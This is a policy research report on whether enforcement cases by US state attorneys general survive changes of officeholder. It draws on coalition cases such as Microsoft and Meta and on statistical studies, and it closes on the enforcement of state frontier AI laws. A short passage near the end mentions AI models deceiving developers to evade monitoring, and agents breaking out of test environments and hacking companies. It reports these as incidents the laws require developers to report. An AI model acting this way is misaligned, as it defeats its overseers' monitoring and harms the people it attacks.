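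Career staff matter less than one might expect to whether a case survives a change of attorney general. Pruitt closed the unit that specialized in pollution, and the case survived anyway. Staff probably affect how well the state pursues a case. New York is the better example of this, because Underwood had helped lead the office for more than a decade and its own lawyers took the ExxonMobil case through trial. Even there, James chose to continue the case, and she shared her predecessors' view of the company.

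Private lawyers clearly gave Oklahoma continuity. A court filing from June 2023, 18 years after the suit began, still lists Page and several Motley Rice lawyers among the state's counsel. They had an obvious interest in continuing, but it is conjecture that they persuaded Pruitt to keep the case, and Page's restaurant story suggests that they had little influence over him. OK Energy Today's *Court doesn't accept poultry pollution lawsuit settlements* (2026) reports that Governor Stitt accused Drummond of "prioritizing the interests of out-of-state trial lawyers", though Stitt was Drummond's political opponent. New York's case reached trial without a private firm working for a share of the recovery, so such lawyers may help a case survive but aren't always necessary.

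Voter support is the most speculative explanation. Tourism on the Illinois River is important to eastern Oklahoma, and abandoning the suit might have angered people there. But Pruitt won in 2010 even though his opponent had publicized the poultry donations. By 2026 much of the organized pressure favored ending the suit, and thirty state legislators and the main farm groups supported the settlement in court. Stitt said that Drummond could have "simply withdrawn from the 20-year-old Democratic lawsuit", according to the Seminole Producer. This evidence doesn't show what voters wanted, and no attorney general in the three states has said that public opinion kept a case going.

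Echols will face the same choices in January 2027. He can defend the judgment, ask the appeals court to replace it with Drummond's settlement, or negotiate a third agreement that Frizzell might accept. Dropping the case would be much harder than it would have been for Pruitt, because the state has already won an order and would have to persuade a court to cancel it.

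## Multistate coalitions when a member changes hands

Oklahoma sued the poultry companies alone, so the case depended on whoever was the state's attorney general. In a multistate coalition, the other members can continue a case after one leaves. How hard that is depends largely on how much of the work the departing state was doing.

### How a coalition shares the work

A coalition usually begins when one or a few offices that have already investigated a company invite others to join. *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman 2020) describes the coalition's structure as a pyramid. A few lead states at the top organize document review, file the first lawsuits and negotiate with the company, often through an executive committee of several offices. Below them, other states lend staff, share costs and join regular strategy calls. Some states only sign the final settlement but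 still receive part of the money.

The same offices tend to lead multistate coalitions. Dishman cites a count by the political scientist Paul Nolette in which New York led twice as often as the next most active state. The rest of the top ten were California, Massachusetts, Texas, Florida, Illinois, Ohio, Connecticut, Oregon and Washington. The Texas and Ohio offices will change party in January 2027.

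States that sue under federal law can sign one joint complaint. When they rely on their own consumer laws, each state often files a nearly identical complaint in its own courts. Either way, every state remains a separate plaintiff and can settle its own claims. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*, attorneys general from both parties said at a NAAG forum that any state can leave a coalition at any time. NAAG helps with administration but doesn't choose the targets or approve the settlements.

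The executive committee also proposes how to divide the money, and that can cause resentment. Crowell, a law firm that attended a NAAG conference in 2024, reports that the attorneys general of Illinois and the Northern Mariana Islands worried that some committees' plans were unfair to other members.

When an ordinary member leaves, the coalition loses that state's claims and perhaps a lawyer or two, but if a lead state leaves, the coalition may also lose the lawyers who know the evidence, work with the expert witnesses and have negotiated with the company for years. The remaining states can replace them, but that takes time and money, and a trial date may be close.

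A lead state can also cause problems if it stays in the coalition under a new attorney general who doubts the case. Open Casebook's teaching materials, *Multistate Advocacy*, include an invented case about an Ohio retailer that sells its customers' data. Ohio's longtime consumer lawyer has always joined the executive committee's calls, but one day the state's new chief deputy attorney general joins too and expresses hope that the investigation won't become a "witch-hunt" against a prominent Ohio company. Students must decide what the other states should do. Those states would have good reason to speak carefully on the next call, but they could hardly run the case without talking to a member of its executive committee.

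### The Microsoft case passes to new attorneys general

The antitrust suit against Microsoft is a good test case because the attorney general's office changed party in two of the coalition's largest states during the trial. The US Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in May 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, partly by bundling its own web browser with the operating system.

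Texas had once led the states' antitrust work on Microsoft but left the coalition days before it filed suit, according to CNNfn's *State exits Microsoft suit* (1998). Its attorney general, Dan Morales, was concerned about the effect on Texas technology companies, which included the computer makers Compaq and Dell. The coalition went ahead because other offices were already heavily involved. When the Justice Department announced the case, the attorneys general of Iowa, New York and Connecticut appeared for the states.

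The trial began on October 19, 1998. Two weeks later, voters in California and New York elected Democrats to replace Republican attorneys general. In California, Bill Lockyer succeeded Dan Lungren, who had run for governor and lost. In New York, Eliot Spitzer narrowly beat the incumbent, Dennis Vacco, who had helped announce the suit. Both Democrats took office in January 1999, during the trial.

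Lockyer and Spitzer both continued the case. The judge's *Findings of Fact*, issued that November, name Spitzer as the attorney general suing for New York, and Lockyer publicly welcomed the findings. In June 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but canceled an order to break up the company. That September, more than two and a half years after taking over their predecessors' suit, the two men jointly promised to seek "strong and effective relief" (Galli 2001, *Two State AGs Seek Strong Remedies*).

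This was a fairly easy case to inherit. The trial had already started, the Justice Department was doing much of the work, and the states were winning. Lockyer and Spitzer also belonged to a party that is generally comfortable with antitrust enforcement. Their decisions show that a large coalition can survive two cross-party handovers at once, but they don't show whether it could do so if the new officeholders disliked the case.

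### South Carolina and New Mexico leave

South Carolina left the coalition in December 1998. Its Republican attorney general, Charlie Condon, had brought the state into the suit himself and just won re-election. He said that a planned $4.2 billion merger between America Online and Netscape, the maker of a rival browser, proved that competition was working. According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2000), a spokesman recalled that Condon had read about the merger in a newspaper and concluded the market had corrected the problem.

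The Justice Department told CNNfn that South Carolina's withdrawal would have "zero impact" on the case. A spokesman for New York's attorney general called it a "non-event", adding that South Carolina had contributed few resources and that states "sign on and off with great regularity". Both were trying to limit bad publicity, but they turned out to be right. Microsoft hoped that other states would follow, but none did for two and a half years.

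New Mexico settled separately in July 2001, a few weeks after the appeals court ruling. Attorney General Patricia Madrid had inherited the case from Tom Udall, a fellow Democrat, in January 1999. *New Mexico Settles with Microsoft* (Galli 2001) reports that Madrid no longer thought a breakup appropriate or likely. Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, pointed out that she had inherited the suit, implying that she was less attached to it than the attorneys general who had started it. That may be true, but the court ruling is a more obvious reason for her timing, since she had already kept New Mexico in the coalition for two and a half years.

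Her terms show why leaving can be attractive. Microsoft agreed to pay New Mexico's legal costs and, under a most-favored-nation clause, to give the state the benefit of any remedy the remaining plaintiffs later won. New Mexico gave up its influence over the case but kept its share of the result. Pinsent Masons put the state's legal costs at roughly $100,000, which is very little for more than three years of litigation against one of the world's largest companies. The other states had been doing nearly all the work, so they could easily manage without New Mexico.

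### The split of November 2001

A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ordered the parties to negotiate around the clock until November 2, 2001. The Justice Department reached a deal with Microsoft that day. On November 6, nine of the 18 remaining states accepted a revised version, while the other nine and the District of Columbia kept litigating. New York settled and California did not, although their attorney general's offices had changed party at the same time.

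Jay Himes, the head of New York's antitrust bureau, defended the settlement to a Senate committee in December (*Testimony of Mr. Jay Himes*, 2001). He and a lawyer from Ohio had been the states' main negotiators. Himes argued that a court might not have ordered everything Microsoft had agreed to, such as an on-site technical committee with access to its source code. The settlement would also take effect at least a year earlier than a contested order. Lockyer said the terms failed to provide "adequate remedies" for Microsoft's conduct, according to the Daily Lobo's *Split decision reached in Microsoft case* (2001).

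If new attorneys general were less committed to the case than those who filed it, they should have settled more often. The table sorts the 18 states by whether the attorney general had changed since May 1998.

| Attorney general in November 2001 | Settled | Kept litigating |
|---|---|---|
| New, from the other party | New York | California, Utah |
| New, from the same party | Michigan, North Carolina | Massachusetts, Minnesota |
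| Same person as in May 1998 | Illinois, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Ohio, Wisconsin | Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Kansas, West Virginia |

Four of the seven states with new attorneys general kept litigating, compared with five of the 11 whose attorney general had not changed. The difference amounts to about one state, which is too small to conclude much, but new attorneys general were not noticeably more likely to settle. Party doesn't explain who settled either, because seven Democrats and two Republicans settled, and the same number of each kept litigating.

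Local industry may explain why a few states kept litigating. Microsoft's rivals Netscape and Sun were based in California, and Novell had deep roots in Utah. But Iowa, Kansas and West Virginia also kept litigating, and they had no comparable companies. New York and Ohio had spent weeks negotiating the deal, which probably made them more inclined to think its concessions worthwhile.

The coalition split into settling states and litigating states. In February 2002, Spitzer's office wrote the court brief for all the settling states, *Memorandum of Law of the Settling States* (Spitzer, Himes and Schwartz, 2002). California had hired the prominent trial lawyer Brendan Sullivan "for the benefit of the litigating states", as Lockyer told eWeek. The litigating states also came under political pressure. *Microsoft Case Holdouts Are in Cross Hairs* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) reports that a California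 legislator who helped oversee the budget questioned whether the state could afford the case.

These states gained little by continuing. In November 2002, Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement with small changes and gave them a very similar order. Massachusetts appealed and lost (Carlson, 2004, *Microsoft Moves Closer to Wiping Its Antitrust Slate Clean*). The states lost experienced lawyers when New York left, but that probably didn't decide the outcome. The Justice Department had settled too, and the appeals court had already narrowed the findings against Microsoft. Himes even pointed out that staying had an advantage, since the settlement set a minimum and the remaining states could ask for more without risking what the others had obtained.

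Enforcement continued after Spitzer and Lockyer were replaced. In January 2008, several states were asking the court to extend its oversight of Microsoft, which the company opposed, according to Law360. The states included New York and California, where Andrew Cuomo and Jerry Brown had taken over as attorney general a year earlier. Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the oversight until November 2009.

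### Leaving without a change of attorney general

Ten attorneys general sued in June 2019 to block T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, a rival mobile phone company. New York and California led the group, and several other states joined over the summer. Mississippi and Colorado settled and left in October, and Texas and Nevada did the same in November, before the trial began in December.

All four attorneys general had brought their own states into the case only months earlier, so none of them was abandoning a predecessor's work. T-Mobile offered each state something its residents could see. It promised fast 5G coverage in Mississippi and made similar promises to Colorado, where Dish, a television company planning to become a mobile carrier, agreed to base its wireless business with at least 2,000 jobs. Such offers cost a company little compared with losing a merger worth billions of dollars, and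 an attorney general can easily explain them to voters.

The other 13 states and the District of Columbia, including both lead states, still went to trial and lost in February 2020. The judge's reasons mostly concerned how the merged company and Dish would compete, so the four exits probably had little effect on the result. But if the same exits had come just after an election, researchers measuring the effects of elections might have attributed them to new officeholders, when the company's offers would have explained them equally well.

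### Wisconsin and the Affordable Care Act

A change of party had a much more direct effect on the 2018 suit against the Affordable Care Act. Twenty states, led by Texas and Wisconsin, asked a federal court in Texas to strike down the health insurance law. Wisconsin's attorney general at the time was Brad Schimel, a Republican. Josh Kaul, who beat Schimel that November, had promised to leave the suit. He did so in March 2019, as soon as a judge temporarily blocked Act 369's limits on dropping cases.

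Colorado, Michigan and Nevada, which had also replaced Republican attorneys general with Democrats in the same election, joined the states defending the health law. None of the three had been a plaintiff, but their previous attorneys general had not joined the defense.

The case continued after Wisconsin, one of its two leaders, left. Texas and the remaining states took it to the US Supreme Court, which ruled in 2021 that the states had no right to sue because the law did not harm them. The coalition could manage fairly easily without Wisconsin because Texas had a large staff and was already doing much of the legal work. The main questions were also legal, so the remaining states did not need Wisconsin's witnesses or company documents.

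### The national opioid settlement

The same four Democrats treated the opioid litigation differently. Dozens of attorneys general from both parties had been investigating the industry together since 2017. In July 2021 the states announced a settlement worth up to $26 billion with Johnson & Johnson and the three largest drug distributors. Colorado, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin all joined it, as did Mississippi under Lynn Fitch.

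Handovers had little to do with which states refused the distributors' part of the deal. Forty-six states eventually accepted it, and Alabama, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia did not. West Virginia had already settled its own claims with these companies. The attorneys general of Alabama and Washington had held office for years and refused because they wanted better terms. Of the four states, only Oklahoma had a new attorney general, and he came from his predecessor's party.

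As in Fitch's case, joining took little determination. But the contrast with the health insurance suit shows how much the subject of a case matters. Kaul left a coalition that wanted to end a health insurance program his party supported, but stayed with one that sought money from drug companies.

### Meta and child safety

The suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provide the most recent evidence. According to PBS, the attorneys general of California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led the investigation. In October 2023, 33 states sued together in federal court and others filed separately, bringing the total to 42, according to the Washington State Attorney General's office. The states accused Meta of designing its apps to be addictive to children and of misleading the public about the dangers.

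The federal group shrank before trial, mainly because of Meta's demands for documents. MLex's *Meta's discovery requests driving US states from social media addiction litigation* reports that states kept dropping out as Meta made these demands. Michigan left when its deadline to hand over documents arrived, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan dropped out of lawsuit against Meta* (2026), although Dana Nessel had been its attorney general throughout. A company can thus make membership more burdensome for a small or busy office even when the attorney general stays the same.

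California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the case to trial first, on August 18, 2026. Eight days later Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years. It also accepted default time limits for users under 18, a block on overnight use that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor. The judge approved the deal within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, as listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

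| State | Change of attorney general since October 2023 | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Republican to Republican | Went to trial, then settled |
| New Jersey | Democrat to Democrat | Went to trial, then settled |
| Pennsylvania | Democrat to Republican | Joined the settlement |
| Virginia | Republican to Democrat | Joined the settlement |
| Florida | Republican to Republican | Refused the settlement |
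| Michigan | None | Left the federal suit, then joined the settlement |

Kentucky and New Jersey provide the strongest evidence of continuity, because their new attorneys general kept the case and helped take it to trial on behalf of a much larger group. The signatures from Pennsylvania and Virginia are weaker evidence, even though both offices had changed party. Michigan signed too, after leaving the suit, so a signature doesn't prove that a state had worked on the case.

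Florida is the only early leader that refused the deal, and the others settled without it. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm to children and promised to go to trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida AG Rejects Meta Settlement but Takes $1.2M From Deloitte Over DEI* (2026). Uthmeier had replaced Ashley Moody, a fellow Republican, in 2025. But Moody had already filed Florida's suit separately in 2023, so the state was acting independently before he took office. Uthmeier was also due to face voters in November 2026, and rejecting a technology company's offer was probably good politics.

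A state can recover a large sum without joining a coalition. New Mexico declined to join, won its own trial against Meta earlier in 2026, and secured almost $1 billion. It will also supervise Meta's practices for five years. Its attorney general's office told Searchlight New Mexico that the state would get more than eight times as much per resident as the other states, though the office has an obvious interest in that comparison. Texas also made a separate deal with Meta worth more than $1 billion, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The coalition still obtained a very large settlement without three states, including two of the three largest.

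The settlement payments will last through at least two elections in most states. Georgia, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio joined under Republican attorneys general and will have Democratic ones in January 2027. Meta's auditor can take concerns to the attorneys general, so if one new officeholder ignores a problem, dozens of others may still learn of it. A single-state settlement has no such backup. But when many offices share responsibility, each may assume that another is reading the reports.

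### Texas and the Google advertising case

Texas will be a harder test, because it has led a major coalition against a technology company and its attorney general's office is about to change party. In December 2020, Ken Paxton and nine other Republican attorneys general sued Google, accusing it of illegally monopolizing the systems that websites and advertisers use to trade online ads. More states joined later, including Nevada, which had a Democratic attorney general.

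Nathan Johnson will inherit whatever remains of the case in January 2027. Texas will still be the lead state unless Johnson gives up the role or the members agree on another leader. He has good reasons to keep it. He has named antitrust as a priority, and in April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for the US Justice Department and another group of states in a similar case against Google. Paxton also hired private law firms whose lawyers hold much of the knowledge of the case and can stay on after he leaves. If Johnson withdrew, the other states would need a new lead office and would have to either replace those firms or persuade them to continue without Texas.

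Republican coalitions may suffer more than the Google case does. James Tierney, a Harvard professor who has advised more than thirty attorneys general, told NPR that other conservative offices have good lawyers but lack the "heft" and staff of Texas. He was discussing conservative legal causes in general, but a smaller Republican office that wants to pursue a technology company will also have one fewer large partner from its own party.

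That gives some support to Swain Wood's prediction that the 2026 elections will produce more bipartisan coalitions on economic issues. With fewer large offices, Republicans may have to work with Democrats to bring expensive cases. The Meta settlement shows that both parties are still willing to work together. But Wood advises companies and benefits if they expect more joint investigations.

In a client alert with a more partisan emphasis, Wood and colleagues at WilmerHale warn that companies may face new Democratic-led investigations in states that recently supported Republican efforts. Both predictions could come true, since Georgia or Ohio might join Democrats against one company and a bipartisan group against another. Relations between the parties have been strained, though. Several Republican attorneys general, including Paxton, took their states out of NAAG in 2022. The association has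 since begun alternating its presidency between the parties, according to Kelley Drye, and Johnson could bring Texas back.

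## Statistical studies of attorney general turnover

Case histories can't show how often a new attorney general changes enforcement. Statistical studies compare many states or companies at once. The most relevant study, on mortgage lending, found almost no effect when the office changed party. Other researchers have found signs that elections and campaign contributions influence enforcement, though some of that evidence is weak. None of these studies follows an inherited case from one attorney general to the next.

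### Mortgage lending when the office changes party

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, allowed state attorneys general to enforce federal consumer finance law as well as state law. Its drafters wanted the states to step in if federal regulators eased enforcement. Critics warned that the law in a state would in practice change whenever a new attorney general brought a different party's priorities.

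Feinstein, Meng and Padi (2019) tested that warning in *Political Transitions & Firm Behavior in Highly Regulated Sectors*. They first used data on every residential mortgage made between 2004 and 2013, according to Public Citizen's *Are state attorneys general enforcing Dodd-Frank in a fair, non-partisan way?* They used lenders' behavior to infer how much enforcement lenders expected, since a lender that expects a stricter attorney general should make fewer of the loans most likely to attract a lawsuit, or offer them on different terms. They found no evidence of such changes after the office switched party. Lending was much the same under Republican and Democratic attorneys general once they controlled for other factors.

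A later version, revised in 2023, added elections for governor. The researchers compared mortgage markets before and after elections for each office, then separately used difference-in-differences to study the states where an election had changed the party in control. Suppose, for example, that high-interest loans fall from 20% to 15% of lending in states where the office changed party, and from 20% to 16% in states where it did not. The four-point fall in the second group probably reflects national conditions, so the estimated effect of the change of party is the extra one-point fall in the first group.

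The method is useful for a period when lending boomed and then collapsed nationwide. It assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same path. That assumption could fail if, for example, a severe local housing crash both reduced lending and turned voters against the party in office.

The researchers tested three theories, which were that uncertainty before an election depresses lending, that incumbents try to stimulate the economy before they face voters, and that lending shifts when a new party takes over. They found few significant effects and no consistent support for any of the theories. A few significant results are unsurprising even if elections have no effect, because in 40 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance. Feinstein still listed the study as a working paper in June 2026.

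### Why lenders may not have reacted

The authors concluded in the first version that "dual enforcement does not mean inconsistent enforcement". That goes further than their data, which cover loans rather than lawsuits. Lenders may have expected steady enforcement under both parties, as the authors suggest, but they would have behaved the same way if they had little fear of attorneys general from either party.

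The Dodd-Frank powers probably worried few lenders during most of the period. The power to enforce federal law took effect only in July 2011, so it could not have influenced a lender making loans in 2005. State attorneys general have also used it sparingly. Chopra and Frotman (2025), the former director and general counsel of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, count about fifty actions in more than a decade, which is not many for a country with thousands of lenders. All fifty states have taken part in at least one action, and Chopra and Frotman present the participation of both parties as a success.

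Attorneys general could already sue under state law, but a federal rule barred them from suing national banks to enforce it until the US Supreme Court struck down that restriction in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). For about half of the period, some of the largest lenders therefore had good reason to think that no attorney general could sue them under state law.

The way attorneys general divided the work may also have hidden an effect. Totten's *The Enforcers & the Great Recession* credits a "small band" of them with the main cases against subprime lenders between about 2000 and 2008. Inside Mortgage Finance's *State AGs, Federal Agencies and Banks Finally Agree* reported that 49 states later joined the $25 billion foreclosure settlement. A national lender would have faced the same few leaders, or the same large coalition, whichever party won the office in a state that wasn't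 leading the work. A change of party in a leading state might have mattered more, but there were too few leading states to move a national average much.

Lenders respond to government lawsuits that they take seriously. *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a series of US Justice Department suits in the 2010s. The department accused large lenders of fraud in a program that insures mortgages through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), and it obtained more than $5 billion in settlements. The targeted banks and similar ones quickly left the FHA market. In areas that had relied heavily on those banks, FHA lending fell by 20%, with no sign that the remaining loans were safer.

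The mortgage result therefore seems more likely to mean that the party of one state's attorney general gave lenders little information about their chance of being sued than that lenders ignore enforcement. Some lenders may also have anticipated an election result and adjusted beforehand, in which case comparing lending before and after the election would understate their reaction.

It is less clear whether the finding still holds. After Democrats won a majority of attorney general offices in 2018, lawyers predicted more state lawsuits and more multistate enforcement (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Newly Elected Democrat State AGs Likely to Increase Enforcement*, 2018). *State AG Enforcement During CFPB Gap Predicts 2026 Trends*, by Taylor, Watson and Arshad, describes a sharper division by 2025. Democrats were suing large banks and payment platforms, while Republicans were attacking the industry's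 diversity programs and its use of environmental and social criteria. Both parties were pursuing cases about the cost of housing. These lawyers have an interest in making companies nervous, but if the parties now choose different targets, data that end in 2013 could understate the effect of a handover today.

### Antitrust suits and the election calendar

*Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General*, published in *Business and Politics*, follows the same states from 1990 to 2008 and covers all their antitrust actions. Enforcement appeared to rise and fall with the election calendar, and the pattern was stronger under some states' institutions than others. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research organization that hosts a summary of the paper, presents this as an unwelcome consequence of leaving more antitrust enforcement to elected officials.

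An attorney general who wins another term can also time cases to suit a campaign, so enforcement can follow the election cycle even without a handover. This makes the effect of a handover harder to measure. Suppose an office files ten antitrust suits in an election year and six the next year, after a new attorney general takes over. The new attorney general seems to have cut enforcement by 40%, but re-elected attorneys general might show the same drop. A fair comparison would be between the new attorney general and others who were re-elected in the same year.

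A companion study, *An Examination of Multistate Antitrust Enforcement by U.S. State Attorneys General*, examines why some states join multistate antitrust cases far more often than others. It finds that the most important influences were political, including voters' preferences and special interests, along with legal changes that had made joining cheaper. This would help explain why many cases survive a handover, since a new attorney general usually faces the same local industries and nearly the same voters. In the Microsoft case, for instance, California was still home to several of the company's rivals after the state attorney general's office changed party.

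Research on local prosecutors also gives some support to the idea that the electorate matters more than the views of the person it elects. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) uses data on about 4,000 district attorney elections since the 1980s to examine how criminal sentences change in election years. The size of the change depended more on the county's politics than on the district attorney's own ideology. It was also larger in close or contested races, although only the result for sentence length was statistically significant. The comparison with attorneys general is limited, because sending people to prison is very different from suing companies and a county is usually more politically uniform than a state.

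### Campaign contributions and close elections

Wiedemann (2022), in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General*, comes closest to studying what a company gains from a change of attorney general. He compiled data on contributions from publicly traded companies, or their political action committees, to attorney general candidates in 230 elections between 1990 and 2018. He then checked whether state attorneys general took action against each company in the four years after the election.

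Across all the companies, contributions were almost unrelated to investigations. That comparison is unreliable because a company that expects trouble has more reason to contribute. Wiedemann therefore studied close elections, using a method called regression discontinuity. If a candidate wins by half a percentage point, luck probably played a large part, so the companies that backed the winner should resemble those that backed the loser, except that their candidate now holds the office. He left out companies that had given to both sides.

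| Outcome | Companies that backed narrow winners, compared with those that backed narrow losers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated within four years | About 3 to 7 percentage points less likely | No clear effect in several versions of the analysis |
| Size of penalty | Between a half and a third as large | Only 36 penalized companies in elections decided by under 5 points |
| Net investment rate in the following year | 4 to 7 percentage points higher | Only an indirect sign of weaker enforcement |

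The investigation result rests on few events. In the 33 elections decided by less than five points, 662 companies had contributed, and attorneys general investigated 53 of them. Wiedemann's preferred estimate is that backing the winner reduces the chance of investigation by 6 to 7 percentage points, from a rate of 8 to 9% among companies that had backed the loser. That would prevent about three-quarters of investigations. But 53 out of 662 is 8%, so the rate for all contributors was about the same as the rate for the losers' backers alone. Both figures can be right, because the method estimates the gap at the point where an election is practically tied. But they suggest that the true effect, if there is one, is smaller in most elections.

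When Wiedemann treated each election, rather than each company, as one observation, he found no clear effect on investigations in the 22 elections decided by less than three points. The result for penalties is also uncertain because, among the penalized companies, those whose candidate won had already paid larger fines before the election. He calls the evidence on both investigations and penalties suggestive.

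The investment result is stronger. Companies normally increased their capital by about 8% a year, and those that had backed the winner increased it by another 4 to 7 percentage points. This held in every version Wiedemann presents and in the check by election. His explanation is that these companies worry less about lawsuits and are more willing to build or buy equipment. That is plausible, but the response is very large for a modest change in legal risk, since most companies are never investigated. Something else about the winning candidates' backers could have contributed.

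Wiedemann found no larger benefit to companies from backing a winning Republican than from backing a winning Democrat. One might expect a larger benefit if Republican attorneys general were generally easier on business. If the benefit of backing a winner is real, a company's relationship with the new attorney general may matter more than the attorney general's party.

The study can't isolate handovers, because a narrow winner may be an incumbent who stays in office. It also can't separate inherited cases from new ones. Wiedemann could see an investigation only if it ended in a penalty or settlement, or if the attorney general announced its closure. If a successor quietly drops an inquiry into a contributor, the company appears in the data as one that nobody investigated. Lapsed inquiries could therefore account for an unknown share of the effect.

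### Attorneys general who become company lawyers

A company can also gain a connection to the office by hiring someone who used to run it. At least 56 US law firms now have a practice devoted to defending companies against state attorneys general. Researchers were able to trace the careers, from 1991 to 2020, of 194 attorneys general who served at least two years, and found that 25 later worked at a firm with such a practice. The share rose from 6.8% of those who left office before 2005 to 17.9% of those who left afterwards.

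Attorneys general who had run unsuccessfully for governor or senator were more likely than others to join a large law firm. Seven of the 13 who leave office after the November 2026 elections had run for another office that year, so any who lost would fit the pattern. Party made no detectable difference, and there was no clear link between joining a large firm and the number of multistate suits an attorney general had started. A link did appear when the analysis left out the number of lawyers per resident, because the states with the most lawyers also tended to start the most suits. That overlap means the data can't separate the effect of the suits from the effect of the number of lawyers.

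These figures describe careers and don't show what former attorneys general do for their clients. In sixteen interviews from 2018 and 2019, lawyers who had worked in or closely with these offices mostly said that their former colleagues' main value was expertise, because a former attorney general knows what the state wants and can often settle a case faster. Several said it was unusual for one to ask the state directly to drop an investigation. One assistant attorney general had more often seen friendly former colleagues push for a settlement when the office was short of resources. Nine of the sixteen had worked in private practice, so they had some reason to describe that work favorably.

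The New York Times reporter Eric Lipton had given a harsher account in 2014, reporting, for example, that Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, withdrew the state from an investigation into the maker of 5-Hour Energy drinks after the company's lawyers approached him. James Tierney, the Harvard professor, later objected that such episodes were "at most five percent" of what attorneys general do. Lipton replied that the five percent was crucial and often consisted of cases in which the attorney general had overruled the career staff.

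### What averages can hide

Tierney and Lipton could both be right. An office might have 100 open cases against companies when a new attorney general takes over. She drops three that her party dislikes, starts three others and leaves the remaining 97 to the staff. A study of the office's total activity would find no effect because the number of cases is the same, even though the handover ended the cases against three companies.

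The same problem arises with the suit that Texas dropped against Annunciation House, a migrant shelter. In *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*, Horton (2025) uses this suit and one by California's Rob Bonta against ExxonMobil as examples of attorneys general using their powers for political ends. A count of all Texas enforcement would include the Annunciation House suit as just one of many closed cases, but Horton's two prominent examples can't show how often attorneys general behave this way.

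A dataset can also record a case correctly but omit what was in dispute. West Virginia's opioid suits would count as inherited cases that the successor, Patrick Morrisey, continued and settled for money. A variable for "settled" would not show whether he accepted too little, which is the point in dispute.

Counts of multistate cases have a similar limit. Paul Nolette maintains a database of these cases, which Wiedemann used to identify some of the investigations he studied. Sorting the cases by the political party of the attorneys general who joined them can show which subjects attract both Republicans and Democrats, and cases on those subjects are probably safer when an office changes hands. But a list of signatures doesn't show which states did the work, as Michigan's part in the Meta settlement illustrates.

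The mortgage study and the case histories are therefore compatible. Lenders as a group may have had little reason to care who was attorney general, even if particular defendants cared a great deal. The frontier AI laws cover only a few developers, so a state may have at most one or two cases open under them at a time. An average across many companies would be a poor guide to what happens to those cases.

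### How to measure what happens to inherited cases

There may be no study that follows individual inherited cases through handovers. Such a study would need a list of every open investigation, lawsuit and court order against a company on the day a new attorney general took office. For each one, researchers would record its subject, age and stage, the deadline for suing, and whether private lawyers were working on it. They would then follow it for at least four years and note whether the state dropped it, settled it, won or lost. For settlements, they would also want the last offer made before the handover.

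Researchers would need the same information for offices where the attorney general was re-elected on the same day. Some cases fail under every attorney general because witnesses change their stories and courts issue unfavorable rulings, so researchers could identify the effect of the handover only by comparing the two groups.

It would be fairer to compare states where the other party narrowly won the office with states where it narrowly lost. Kansas in 2026 would belong in the first group. But such close elections are rare. Wiedemann found only 33 decided by less than five points in almost three decades, and not all of those changed the party in control.

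The number of cases needed is another obstacle. If re-elected attorneys general drop 10% of their open company cases within two years and successors from the other party drop 15%, a study would need about 680 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each of the five cross-party handovers of November 2026 would have to provide about 136 cases. Even that would be too few, because cases in the same office depend on the same attorney general and so are not independent. Researchers would have to combine data from several elections.

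Researchers could find the lawsuits and many of the orders in court records, but they would need the offices' own files for the investigations. Some states might release a list of closed investigations under their public records laws, or let researchers see the files if they agree not to name companies.

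## Who can enforce the frontier AI laws if the attorney general does not

If the attorney general of California, New York or Illinois chooses not to act, nobody else in that state can collect the main penalties under its frontier AI law. State agencies would still receive reports, and in New York and Illinois they could fine a company that fails to register. In California, employees can sue a company that punishes them for raising concerns. California's local prosecutors may also be able to bring cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They are probably the most useful substitute for the attorney general, but their power depends on a legal question that appears to be unsettled.

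### What the three laws require

The laws apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision.

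A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

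Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. If nobody was hurt, the duty to report such a hack would probably depend on whether the model had deceived its developer and how dangerous the deception was, and two attorneys general could reasonably disagree about that.

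The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Signed September 2025 | Revised April 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
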